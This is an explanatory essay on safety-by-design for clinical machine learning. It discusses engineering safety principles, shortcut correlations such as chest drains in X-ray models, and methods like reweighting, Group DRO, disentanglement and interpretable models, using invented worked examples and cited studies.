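In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply these categories to machine learning. They define safety as minimising both the risk of harm and the epistemic uncertainty about it, which comes from missing knowledge. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold.

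**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of guarding against it, as when an airship is built without hydrogen to rule out a hydrogen fire. In a learned model, the hazard is a pattern that will cause errors in use, so Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend restricting developers to models that people can read and to features that are causally related to the outcome. They saw the benefit at IBM, where they helped build a model to predict which employees would resign. Its readable rules showed that some predictions relied on contracts that obliged staff from acquired companies to stay for a fixed period, a pattern that was accurate in the data but would not continue.

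This strategy can deal with scenario uncertainty and with some ignorance, because a reader may notice an odd rule without having looked for it, but it depends on the reader's knowledge. Requiring a causal link would not have removed the asthma rule, since asthma really did lead to intensive care and so to better survival. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that explaining a complex model after training does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) puts formal verification, a mathematical check that a model meets a specification, in the same category, but finds that these methods face many open challenges before they could guarantee safety.

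**Safety reserves** are the counterpart of a bridge's extra strength. Let θ stand for whatever the developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as the mix of patients. Let R(h, θ) be the average loss of a model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) the loss of the best model that someone who knew θ could have built. The developers then choose the h that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

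max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

The difference in brackets measures how much worse the model does because the developers did not know θ. They calculate this difference for each model under every condition they consider possible, then choose the model whose largest difference is smallest. They can also use the ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor rather than a safety margin.

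The invented hospital with the chest drains shows the effect. The example has two possible conditions, the original collection and untreated emergency patients, and two candidate models, so the better model under each condition can stand in for R*.

| Model (invented figures) | Loss, original collection | Loss, untreated patients | Largest excess over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to drains | 0.029 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
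| Responds to the lung edge | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.008 |

Minimising the average loss on the original collection selects the drain model, whereas minimising the largest excess selects the lung model. The developers can make this choice without knowing anything about drains, but someone has to think of untreated patients as a possible condition and obtain data on them. This kind of reserve therefore protects against scenario uncertainty only within the conditions the developers include. A bridge's spare strength is more general, because it can carry an excess load whatever the cause.

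Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), an earlier version of the argument, explains why the worst case deserves this attention in medicine. If a diagnostic model will serve only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average error. Varshney and Alemzadeh also describe a reserve for fairness, which limits the risk of harm to a protected group to, for example, 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. Developers can calculate this ratio only after somebody has decided which groups to compare and what difference to accept, which is a matter of normative ambiguity.

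**Safe fail** means that a system stays safe when it stops working as intended. For example, a dead man's handle stops a train if the driver loses consciousness. A machine learning model can fail safely by abstaining, which means giving no prediction and leaving the case to a clinician. Models usually abstain near the decision boundary, where two answers are about equally likely. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this method is unreliable for patients unlike any in the training data, because their distance from the boundary is a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct. They recommend always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person.

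Abstention protects against an unknown problem only when the problem makes the patient look unusual or the prediction look doubtful. In the invented collection, 200 of the 9,110 films without a drain show a collapsed lung, so the drain model would put the chance of a collapsed lung at about 2% for any film without a drain. The true figure among the untreated patients is about 10%. But a film without a drain looks ordinary, so the model would clear the patient with high confidence rather than abstain.

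**Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the core of the system, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include open data and interfaces that guide non-specialists. These measures can reduce indeterminacy by influencing what people do with the system. They can also reduce ignorance by involving people with other knowledge. The chest-drain problem was discovered partly because CXR14 was public and a radiologist outside the original team could look through it.

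None of the four strategies resolves normative ambiguity. Van de Poel and Robaey observe that safe-by-design prioritizes one value, while designers often have to weigh several conflicting ones.

### The argument from unidentified hazards

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue as follows:

1. A design measure works only against an identified hazard.
2. Nobody identifies the correlations a system will learn before it is trained.
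3. Therefore, design cannot make such a system safe.

Standard practice supports premise 1. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers must identify potential hazards, assess their risk and then choose safeguards for each. ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, also requires manufacturers to identify hazards. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) gives the usual formula for total risk per year as the sum of f_i × c_i over all possible adverse events, where f_i is how often event i happens in a year and c_i is how much harm it does. An event that nobody has listed adds nothing to the calculated total, however harmful it might be.

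Premise 2 is close to a description of how training works.

Whether clinical AI can be safe by design depends on what "safe" means. If it means free of all risk, clinical AI cannot be safe by design, but this is uninteresting because the same is true of bridges and drugs. The sceptic's objection matters only if it means that design does nothing to reduce the harm from unforeseen correlations.

### Protection against causes nobody has listed

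Premise 1 is false of some familiar safety measures. Lifeboats help whether a ship hits an iceberg or breaks up for a reason no engineer has thought of. Hansson describes the Swedish plan to put nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. If a canister fails for a reason missing from the calculations, the clay should still hold the waste. Gutfraind and Bier make the same point about robust design, which does not require engineers to settle in advance exactly how people will use a system.

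Gutfraind and Bier recommend a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from other fields for systems built on language models. When an earlier study applied the catalogue to a deployed system that gave invented answers, 15% of the strategies looked highly promising and were new to the project. This is some evidence that engineers can borrow useful ideas, but the 15% figure doesn't measure whether those ideas reduce harm.

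To build a barrier, a designer must identify the harm but does not need to know which hazard will cause it. Lifeboats protect people who end up in the water, whatever the cause, but would not help passengers with food poisoning. An unforeseen correlation is a hazard, and the harms it usually causes in a hospital are familiar. A radiologist who reads the film before seeing the model's answer can catch a collapsed lung that the model missed, whether a drain, a marker or something nobody has noticed misled it. This protection depends on independence, which Hansson requires of successive barriers, and a radiologist who has come to rely on the model is no longer independent of it.

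Some training methods are also meant to protect groups of people whom nobody has identified. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) presents one for services such as speech recognition, where the provider often doesn't know which users belong to a minority. The method minimises the worst average loss over all populations that are close enough to the actual one, rather than the average loss on the actual population alone. Closeness is measured by the chi-square divergence, which grows as one population over-represents or under-represents cases found in the other. To cover any group that makes up at least a share α of the population, the permitted divergence has to be (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a group of 10% and 2,401 for a group of 2%.

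Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the resulting worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss of every such group, so if it is low, the loss for each group is also low. The proof requires a minimum group size but no list of groups. It gives no assurance about smaller groups or about patients missing from the training population. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes robust optimisation in medical terms. Developers choose a set of possible populations, and the method minimises the worst risk within that set, so it does not cover populations outside it.

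The guarantee can also be too weak to help. In the invented collection, 200 films (2%) show a collapsed lung but no drain. The drain model gets all 200 wrong. The lung-edge model gets about 20 wrong if it does as well on these films as on the others, so a developer who knew about the group would choose it. A developer who doesn't know about it can use a simplified version of the method, set out in *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024), that compares the models' average loss on the fraction of cases where each does worst. On the worst 2% of films, both models have a loss of 1, because each makes more than 200 mistakes in total. On the worst 5%, or 500 films, the drain model's 290 mistakes give a loss of 0.58 and the lung-edge model's 370 give 0.74, so the drain model again scores better.

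A developer cannot tell from the number of mistakes whether they fall on one kind of patient or are spread across many. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is tightest when losses differ much more between groups than within them. Real training programs use graded losses, which penalise a confident mistake more than a less confident one, and these may distinguish the two models better. Even so, a developer cannot infer from a good worst-case score that the model has stopped using the drain.

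### Hazards known by their kind

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) argues that a consequence may be called unintended because nobody anticipated it, even if somebody could have. This is an objection to the sceptic's premise 2, which treats a hazard as unidentified until someone can describe the exact correlation. The paper recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that works backwards from harm. The team first lists what each affected person could lose, then looks for the conditions that might lead to each loss and turns these into requirements. Next it decides who or what will enforce each requirement, such as a human supervisor or a software check. Finally it examines how that control could fail, for instance by acting too late or stopping too soon.

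The team on the 1990s pneumonia project could have started by imagining the death of a patient whom doctors had sent home. This could happen if the model gave a low risk score to a patient who would survive only with intensive care. The team could therefore have required that nobody use the score for admission decisions until someone had checked how treatment affected the recorded outcomes. It could have written this requirement before training any model, without knowing that one would learn to associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

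Hong and colleagues tried the method on a simple application that recommends hiking trails, using a language model to help produce the lists. They identified 20 groups of affected people, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. They would not otherwise have anticipated some of these, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions. However, this is a position paper with one worked example, and a long list of hazards may still omit important ones. Others have applied structured hazard analysis to clinical AI. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes earlier work with the HAZOP method, in which analysts go through a system's functions and ask how each could deviate from what was intended.

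Premise 2 also places the end of design too early. Training a model, examining it, changing the data and training it again are all part of designing the system. The model's correlations may be unknown before training, but patients are not exposed to them until release, so developers can examine the model in between. Similarly, a steelworks cannot know before casting a beam where it will crack, but it can inspect the beam before anyone builds with it.

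According to the National Academies, engineers validating a learned component should check which parts of an image are responsible for a prediction, and alter backgrounds or irrelevant inputs to see whether the answer changes. Their report gives the example of a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Similar changes to the training data can remove a correlation before the model learns it. The National Academies also conclude that this testing requires advances in both test data and methods of explanation. A more basic limit is that somebody has to decide which inputs are irrelevant, and this is harder for the tissue around a tumour than for the snow behind a bear.

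### What the sceptic is still right about

Safety by design gives no assurance against a kind of correlation nobody has thought of if that correlation leads to a harm nobody is watching for, or gets past the barriers against familiar harms. More careful work before release can reduce this unrecognised ignorance but cannot show that none remains.

Current AI safety testing gives little attention to unknown hazards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts benchmarks by how well people understand the risks they cover. It counts 170 for risks that researchers have already verified and monitor, 33 for behaviour they anticipate but do not fully understand, and 2 for entirely unforeseen behaviour. These benchmarks are not specifically clinical, and the last figure is partly unavoidable because a test author can hardly write questions about something nobody has imagined.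 The paper recommends more open-ended testing that invites outsiders to report harms.

Engineers could instead have the system raise an alarm when it detects anything new. The National Academies explain that such a detector can fail because a network learns to represent only the differences its training task requires, so it may represent a new kind of case exactly like a familiar one. Engineers can measure the detector's accuracy on kinds of novelty they already know, but they have to assume that future kinds will resemble those, which nobody can check before release.

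For this reason van de Poel and Robaey recommend adaptive risk management, in which people keep learning about a technology's risks while it is in use. Design still matters, because some products are easier to monitor and correct than others. For example, a developer can make each prediction traceable to a version of the model and make that version easy for a hospital to switch off. Van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues (2021) reach a similar view in *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* after comparing eight engineering fields. They want designers to develop early detection methods along with the technology, though they found that adaptive risk governance had not yet been combined with safe-by-design. The National Academies propose an "outer loop" for learned systems, in which engineers detect and describe new cases, collect data on them and retrain the model.

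The clinicians who use a system are part of its safety design. Van de Poel and Robaey argue against products so rigid that they leave users no choices, because users are often the first to notice an unexpected hazard and may have to improvise a response. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study of AI in healthcare, some developers considered the risks small because humans would supervise the system, but clinicians pointed out that not every area of practice has a process for catching errors. A regulator in the study said of such a system, "No doubt it will miss things. That has to be built in".

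If a team relies on learning about hazards after release, patients may be harmed before it learns. Adaptive management is hard to defend as a substitute for the earlier measures when the team could have found the hazard by looking at some X-rays. For hazards that remain unknown after reasonable effort, the alternatives are to keep every such system out of use or to release it without monitoring, and monitoring is clearly better than releasing it without. How well monitoring works depends on how visible the harm is. A missed collapsed lung often comes to light soon because the patient gets worse and someone takes another X-ray. If a risk score leads to slightly less care for one group of patients, the results may look like the ordinary course of their illness, and the hospital will not discover the difference unless someone decided before release to record each patient's care and outcome.

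## Limiting what a model can learn

Monitoring finds a harmful correlation only after patients have been exposed to it. Developers can act earlier by changing the data, the type of model or the training procedure so that learning an unwanted correlation no longer lowers the loss. Every such method depends on something the developers already know, whether that is a specific shortcut, the findings that define a disease or the reasons two variables are correlated. Methods that require more of this knowledge can do less about correlations nobody foresaw.

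### Changing the data

The most direct remedy for a shortcut is to collect data in which it does not predict the label, for example by using X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment. If developers cannot collect new data, they can reweight what they have. Let y be the label and c the suspected feature. Each patient then counts in the loss with the weight

w(y, c) = P(y) P(c) / P(y, c)

Here P(y) is the share of patients with that label, P(c) the share with that value of the feature, and P(y, c) the share with both. A combination rarer than expected by chance gets a weight above 1, and one more common than expected gets a weight below 1.

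The invented hospital with the chest drains shows what this does.

| Films (invented figures) | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 800 | 0.11 | 89 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 200 | 4.56 | 911 |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 90 | 8.90 | 801 |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 8,910 | 0.92 | 8,199 |

After weighting, 8.9% of films show a drain both among those with a collapsed lung and among those without, so the drain no longer predicts collapse. The drain model's loss rises from 0.029 to 0.171. The lung-edge model's loss stays at 0.037, provided that model works equally well with and without a drain, so minimising the average loss now selects it.

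The correction depends on very few films. The 290 in the two rare groups make up 17% of the weighted total, so any oddity in them is magnified several times, and reweighting cannot work if a group is empty. The developers must also suspect that the model could rely on drains, and record whether each film shows one. In CXR14, a radiologist had to add that label by hand.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested how well rebalancing works when the label is available. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on films from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They chose training films in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, then tested the networks on an "inverted" set in which the link ran the other way. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly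 worse than guessing. When they repeated films from the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until all four combinations were balanced, the AUC rose to 0.84. It also rose on the collection's ordinary test films, from 0.79 to 0.88.

### Models a person can read

Rebalancing can only deal with a feature somebody suspects. A readable model gives developers a chance to notice one they did not. The additive models that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia have the form

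g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of death. For a probability p, the function g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and β0 is a constant. Each f_j is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each f_jk is a surface that does the same for a pair of features, such as age and pulse. Standard logistic regression allows only straight lines, but here the training program can bend the curves to fit the data. Because the prediction is a sum, a clinician can print each curve and compare it with medical knowledge.

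Suppose, with invented figures, that the constant is −2.2 and that a patient's age adds 0.9, a fast pulse 0.4 and asthma −0.7. The sum is −1.6, which corresponds to a 17% risk of death. A doctor who knows why asthma looks protective in the records can set its contribution to zero, which raises the sum to −0.9 and the risk to 29%. Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing models this way, by deleting a term or letting experts redraw its curve.

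An edit changes one curve, but others may contain the same information, so someone has to look for those too. For example, patients with asthma tend to have inhaler prescriptions, and if prescriptions are an input, their curve may include part of asthma's effect. Deleting asthma as an input and retraining makes this worse, because the program can then learn more of that effect through other inputs that predict asthma.

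The developers do not need to identify the shortcut in advance, but someone reading the model's curves must be able to recognise it. That reader will miss a false curve that looks plausible and may delete a sound one that looks surprising. The inputs must also mean something to the reader. An additive model of an X-ray would have one curve for the brightness of each pixel, and no radiologist could judge whether a single pixel's curve has the right shape.

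Concept bottleneck models are designed to make diagnosis from images easier to interpret. One part of the model predicts named clinical findings from the image, and another part predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from findings such as bone spurs. If the model reports a spur that a doctor doesn't see, the doctor can correct the finding, and the model recalculates the grade. The model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, but someone must list the relevant findings and label the training images with them.

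A model restricted to a list of named findings can still use information that is not on the list. The first part of the model usually reports each finding as a probability, such as the probability that a lung edge is visible. A clinician reads both 0.93 and 0.97 as "yes". But if both parts are trained together to lower the diagnostic loss, the first part can learn to report 0.97 for films with a drain and 0.93 for films without one. The second part, which makes the diagnosis from these probabilities, can then use the presence of a drain, although drains are not on the list. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) showed that the learned findings carry such extra information and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent this. Passing on only "yes" or "no" removes the information carried by small differences in probability, but a pattern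 across many findings can still encode something else, and accuracy suffers if the list is incomplete.

A bottleneck can also move a shortcut into the detection of findings instead of removing it. If films with a drain usually show a lung edge, the part of the model that detects lung edges may respond to the drain. The model's reasoning from findings to diagnosis would then look sound to a clinician, even though the model had inferred the lung edge from the drain.

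### Choosing inputs by their causal role

Varshney and Alemzadeh's advice to restrict a model to causally related features requires developers to say what causes what. For chest X-rays, they might draw a diagram with arrows from a collapsed lung to its visible edge and to treatment, and from treatment to the chest drain. Other arrows would run from the hospital to the metal marker on the film and to the share of patients who are sick. The developers would keep the edge as a feature and exclude the drain and the marker, because their links to the disease depend on decisions that another hospital may make differently.

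"Causally related" must include effects of the disease here, since the lung edge is an effect of the collapse. It is more useful to ask whether the link would survive a change in how the hospital works. Answering that takes knowledge of the hospital as well as of medicine. Where medical knowledge is lacking, the method may discard a good predictor, as a strict designer in 2011 could have done with the tissue around breast tumours.

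Developers can drop an input from a table of patient records by deleting a column, but images have no equivalent columns. Delzer and Bender use microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but 776 of the 931 resting follicles are small and 459 of the 576 growing ones are large. A mask can hide the surrounding tissue but not the follicle's size, which is visible whenever the follicle is.

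### Worst-group training

When developers can name a shortcut but cannot delete it, they can change what training rewards. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the patients into groups by label and shortcut, such as "collapsed lung, no drain". It then looks for the model h that minimises the average loss in whichever group fares worst:

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ L(h(x_i), y_i)

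The sum runs over the n_g patients in group g. In the invented hospital, the drain model gets every film wrong in both rare groups, so its worst-group loss is 1. The lung-edge model's worst-group loss is about 0.10. Group DRO therefore picks the lung-edge model, whereas the comparison on the worst 5% of all films picked the drain model because it didn't use group labels.

The method can fail when a large network memorises the few patients in a rare group. The training loss for those patients then falls almost to zero, even though the network has learned nothing it can apply to similar patients. As Delzer and Bender explain, developers counter this by keeping the network's weights small, stopping training early and adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups.

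Delzer and Bender tested Group DRO and four other correction methods under conditions they consider realistic for medicine. Two of their five image collections are medical. One shows the follicles, and the other shows tissue with and without breast cancer metastases from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. They drew only 1,000 images from each collection except the follicles. In one version, the misleading feature matched the class in 98% of these images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Developers use the validation images to choose a method's settings, and Delzer and Bender conclude that having so few makes the choice unreliable.

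The need for group labels was the other obstacle. The researchers ran each method that requires them twice, once with the true labels and once with labels inferred by Spectral Relevance Analysis. This tool makes a heatmap for each image showing which regions influenced the network, then clusters similar heatmaps so that a person can label a whole cluster at once. It worked less well when the misleading feature was complex or the rare groups were very small, which are also the cases where labelling by hand is hardest.

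Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the method that improved results most consistently, does not use group labels. A program alters an image just enough to change the network's classification, and an expert judges whether the altered image shows the other class. If the program has turned a healthy pink sample purple and the network now classifies it as cancer, the expert still labels it healthy. The altered image is added to the training data with the expert's label. Repeating this adds examples to the rare group, even if it had none before.

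The expert does not have to suspect colour beforehand, which is an advantage over the other methods. But the expert must be able to tell healthy tissue from cancer in an artificial image. In large experiments, an unbiased model can replace the expert, but a hospital that needs the method has no such model. Bender also helped invent the technique, so a comparison by another group would be welcome.

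### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Feature disentanglement works on the network's internal values. In Müller and Berens's version, an encoder turns each image into two short lists of numbers, z1 and z2. The network must predict the diagnosis from z1 and the known shortcut, such as the patient's sex, from z2. Training minimises

average prediction loss + λ D(z1, z2)

where D measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other and λ sets how much that counts. If the penalty works, information about sex collects in z2 and stays out of z1. The researchers compared several choices of D, among them distance correlation, which is zero only when the lists are independent, and an estimate of mutual information, the amount that one list reveals about the other. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to predict sex from a single shared list while the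 encoder learns to make it fail.

Besides the chest X-rays, the experiments used retinal scans with and without drusen, small deposits under the retina. The shortcut in these scans was an artificial filter that imitates scanner noise. The training data again contained a 95% correlation, and the inverted test reversed it.

| Method | AUC for effusion, inverted test | AUC for drusen, inverted test | Accuracy of reading sex from the diagnostic values (chance is 50%) |
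|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did practically as well as the best disentanglement, even though sex could still be partly read from the values used for the diagnosis. This is possible because a network can hold information without using it. On the retinal scans, combining rebalancing with distance correlation reached 0.98 against 0.90, though the rebalanced networks varied considerably between training runs. Disentanglement seems worth adding where labels exist, but most of the gain over ordinary training came from balanced data.

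Distance correlation helped little with effusion without rebalancing, plausibly because sex and diagnosis agree in 95% of films. Accurate values for one must then resemble accurate values for the other, so the penalty also discourages accurate diagnosis. This cannot be the full explanation, however, because mutual information worked well on the same unbalanced films. Training with mutual information took 52 minutes, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

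How much the corrections helped also depended on the strength of the correlation. For the retinal scans, they clearly helped only once the correlation reached about 90%, while for the X-rays several already helped at 70% to 85%. Müller and Berens defend their choice of 95% by pointing to the COVID-19 collections that DeGrave and colleagues examined, in which the correlation was similarly strong. They also repeat that study's warning that a network may have several shortcuts available and can switch to another when developers block one.

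*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) tried to block several suspected factors at once. Its network reserves one part of its internal values for the main task and one for each factor. Training penalises the mutual information between the main part and all the others together. In one experiment, the network had to tell from a slice of a brain scan whether a person was under 51 or over 57. Two factors, the person's sex and which of two national studies had supplied the scan, each matched the age group in 90% of the 2,896 training scans.

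With ordinary training, accuracy was 96.3% on validation scans with the same correlations as the training scans and 27.2% on scans with the correlations reversed, where guessing would give 50%. MIMM-X scored 84.2% on the first set and 82.8% on the reversed scans. An earlier version of the method, which separates out only one factor at a time and so blocked only one of the two shortcuts, scored 45.7% on the reversed scans.

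Rebalancing again came close, with 81.9% on the reversed scans. On chest X-rays with sex and age as the shortcuts, the two methods scored almost the same, at 70.3% and 70.4%. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled the number of brain scans to process, but a hospital might gladly accept the extra computing time in exchange for a simpler method.

The brain experiment also shows how easily a developer could choose the wrong model. MIMM-X includes an adjustment that stops the easier tasks from dominating training. Without it, the network scored 94.2% on the validation scans, ten points above the complete method, but only 33.2% on scans with the correlations reversed. Anybody who chose by the validation score would have preferred the version that relied on the shortcuts. Fay and colleagues could detect this because they had planted the correlations and could reverse them.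 They acknowledge that developers must specify the factors in advance, and they leave the discovery of unknown ones to future work.

### Learning from a clean teacher

Labelling a shortcut in every image is expensive. Boland and colleagues reduce the work by curating a small set of images without the shortcut and training a "teacher" network on it. A "student" network then learns from the large, contaminated set. The researchers attach small classifiers to the inner layers of both networks, and the student's loss includes a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher:

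prediction loss + Σ α_i D_KL(p_i ‖ q_i)

The student's classifier at layer i gives the probabilities p_i, and the teacher's gives q_i. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p_i is from q_i, and α_i is the weight of layer i. The inner layers matter because the effects of shortcuts can be seen there. A network that could rely on noise across the whole image was already overconfident in its earliest layers, while one that could rely on a small square became overconfident only in later layers.

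The team planted these marks in CheXpert films so that they appeared with every collapsed lung and in no other training film. With a square in a fixed place, an ordinary network found every collapsed lung in films with the square and none in films without it, a gap in sensitivity of 100 percentage points. The gap fell to 8 points for the student, whose teacher had learned from a fifth of the films. The student's AUC on films from another hospital was 0.76, compared with 0.55 for ordinary training and 0.74 for a network trained on films without planted marks. When the student matched only the teacher's final answers, the gap was still 66 points. The noise was harder to suppress and left a gap of 38 points.

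The student also did far better than Group DRO. With the square in 95% of the collapsed-lung films, the gap was 98 points for Group DRO and 9 for the student. The comparison somewhat favors the student, because Boland and colleagues ran the rival methods with recommended settings rather than tuning them to these data. The student's advantage also came from a teacher that had seen images without the mark.

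To test how clean the teacher's images need to be, the researchers let the planted marks back into a small share of its positive films. The noise and the fixed square made the student worse when they appeared in only 5% of those films, but a square whose position varied did no noticeable harm even at 15%. Boland and colleagues therefore advise curators to remove the most obvious features first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

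This makes distillation less demanding than methods that need a label for every image, and a teacher trained on as few as 56 skin images still reduced the bias considerably. But curators can remove only the sources of bias they recognise. In these experiments, "clean" meant free of the planted marks. If some of the X-rays also showed real chest drains, as CheXpert X-rays can, a teacher could have learned to rely on them and passed that reliance on to the student model.

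### Why pooled data are not enough

Most of these methods require someone to name the shortcut, label it or keep it out of a curated dataset. Invariant learning instead tries to find features whose link to the label stays the same across hospitals and discards those whose link varies. Developers don't have to name any feature, but they must say which hospital each patient came from. Large medical datasets sometimes lack this information, so it would be useful to discover the invariant features from the pooled data alone.

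*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible in general without further assumptions or information. An invented example shows why. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, half of them from sick patients, and a program can use two features, A and B. The table gives, for two possible worlds, the percentage of X-rays in which each feature points to the right diagnosis.

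| Invented figures | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, feature A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| World 1, feature B | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| World 2, feature A | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| World 2, feature B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In World 1, A is the stable feature and B depends on the hospital. In World 2, the reverse is true. Suppose that the two features' errors are independent at each hospital and equally common for sick and healthy patients. The pooled films then look the same in both worlds: both features are right in 64% of them, only A in 16%, only B in 16% and neither in 4%. A program given only pooled films, however many, must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and it will be wrong in one of them.

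Recording the hospital solves the problem. Lin and colleagues also work out when other information, such as the date of a scan, can be used instead. This information must reveal variation in how each unwanted feature predicts the label. Among patients with the same values of the stable features, it must not help predict the label. Otherwise, the way the stable features predict the label would appear to vary too. In the example, the year could be used instead of the hospital if the hospitals had supplied their films in different years.

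An assumption can also supply the missing information. A radiologist who learned that A is the edge of a lung and B a metal marker would choose A without seeing the hospital labels, using knowledge that the films do not contain. The theorem therefore does not rule out every method that works without labels, but each must get that information from another source, and developers should ask what the source is.

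### Doing without labels

The order in which a network learns may help identify neglected groups of patients. Just Train Twice trains a first network, treats the patients it gets wrong as a neglected group, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. This assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the disease, so that the first network's mistakes are the patients for whom the shortcut fails. In Boland and colleagues' test with a fixed square in 95% of the collapsed-lung films, the method left a sensitivity gap of 95 points, slightly worse than the 91 points with ordinary training. Group DRO also did worse than ordinary training, so the untuned settings may be part of the reason.

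Knowledge of where the disease is can also limit what a model learns. Bai and colleagues prepare a network for its task by training it to outline lesions or to match each image with a medical phrase. They report that both methods draw the network's attention towards the lesion and that the phrases work better. These methods require someone to outline the lesions or supply the phrases, but not to list the distractions. The phrases in this study came from the diagnostic labels, so they added no description of the individual patient. The approach also assumes that the useful evidence lies inside the lesion.

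In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire look for the shortcut inside the network. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a tube or a rib. A rater then decides which features should not affect the diagnosis. A language model could do this for thousands of features if it received a description of the images that activate each one most strongly.

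Once the rater has marked a feature, training adds a penalty for relying on it:

prediction loss + λ E[ν(z, v)²]

Here z stands for the network's internal values, v for the direction in them that corresponds to the feature, and ν for how much the output responds to that feature. The network may still represent the chest drain, but training now penalizes it for using the drain in the diagnosis. Disentanglement, by contrast, tries to remove information about the drain from the values used for diagnosis.

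In their medical experiment on CheXpert, Fel and colleagues identified the spurious features automatically and report that accuracy in the worst group reached its maximum. This is encouraging because no one had to label the shortcut in each training image. But the researchers had to know the groups to compute worst-group accuracy, so the experiment tests whether the method can find a shortcut they could already check for, not how many unknown shortcuts it would miss.

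Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies to an automatic rater, which supplies the missing information from general medical knowledge and will share the gaps in that knowledge. A language model would probably mark a chest drain as irrelevant to whether a lung has collapsed, but before 2011 it might well have wrongly marked the tissue around a breast tumour as irrelevant too. No rater, human or automatic, can give a good answer for a feature that mixes the lung edge with the drain. It is sensible to have the program propose suspect features and a clinician review those that most affect the diagnosis.

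### Should hospitals insist on readable models?

Even if people cannot name every shortcut a model might learn, they could require models in which shortcuts are visible. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasons that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards cannot be wholly faithful, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Her theoretical reason is that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

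Results on the pneumonia records support Rudin's view that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. Caruana and colleagues' additive model with pairs of features had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for random forests, an opaque method that averages many decision trees. The evidence is weaker for images. Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and concept bottlenecks can match ordinary networks on some tasks, but a reader still has to trust the part that turns pixels into examples or findings. One modest rule Rudin proposes is that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well.

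Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the other side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because experience showed that it worked. Medical theories about causes have often been incomplete or wrong. London concludes that careful validation for a defined use is what justifies relying on a system. If a hospital gives up accuracy to get an explanation, more patients' diagnoses are missed. He adds that a readable model can also mislead, since people tend to mistake a plausible association for a cause.

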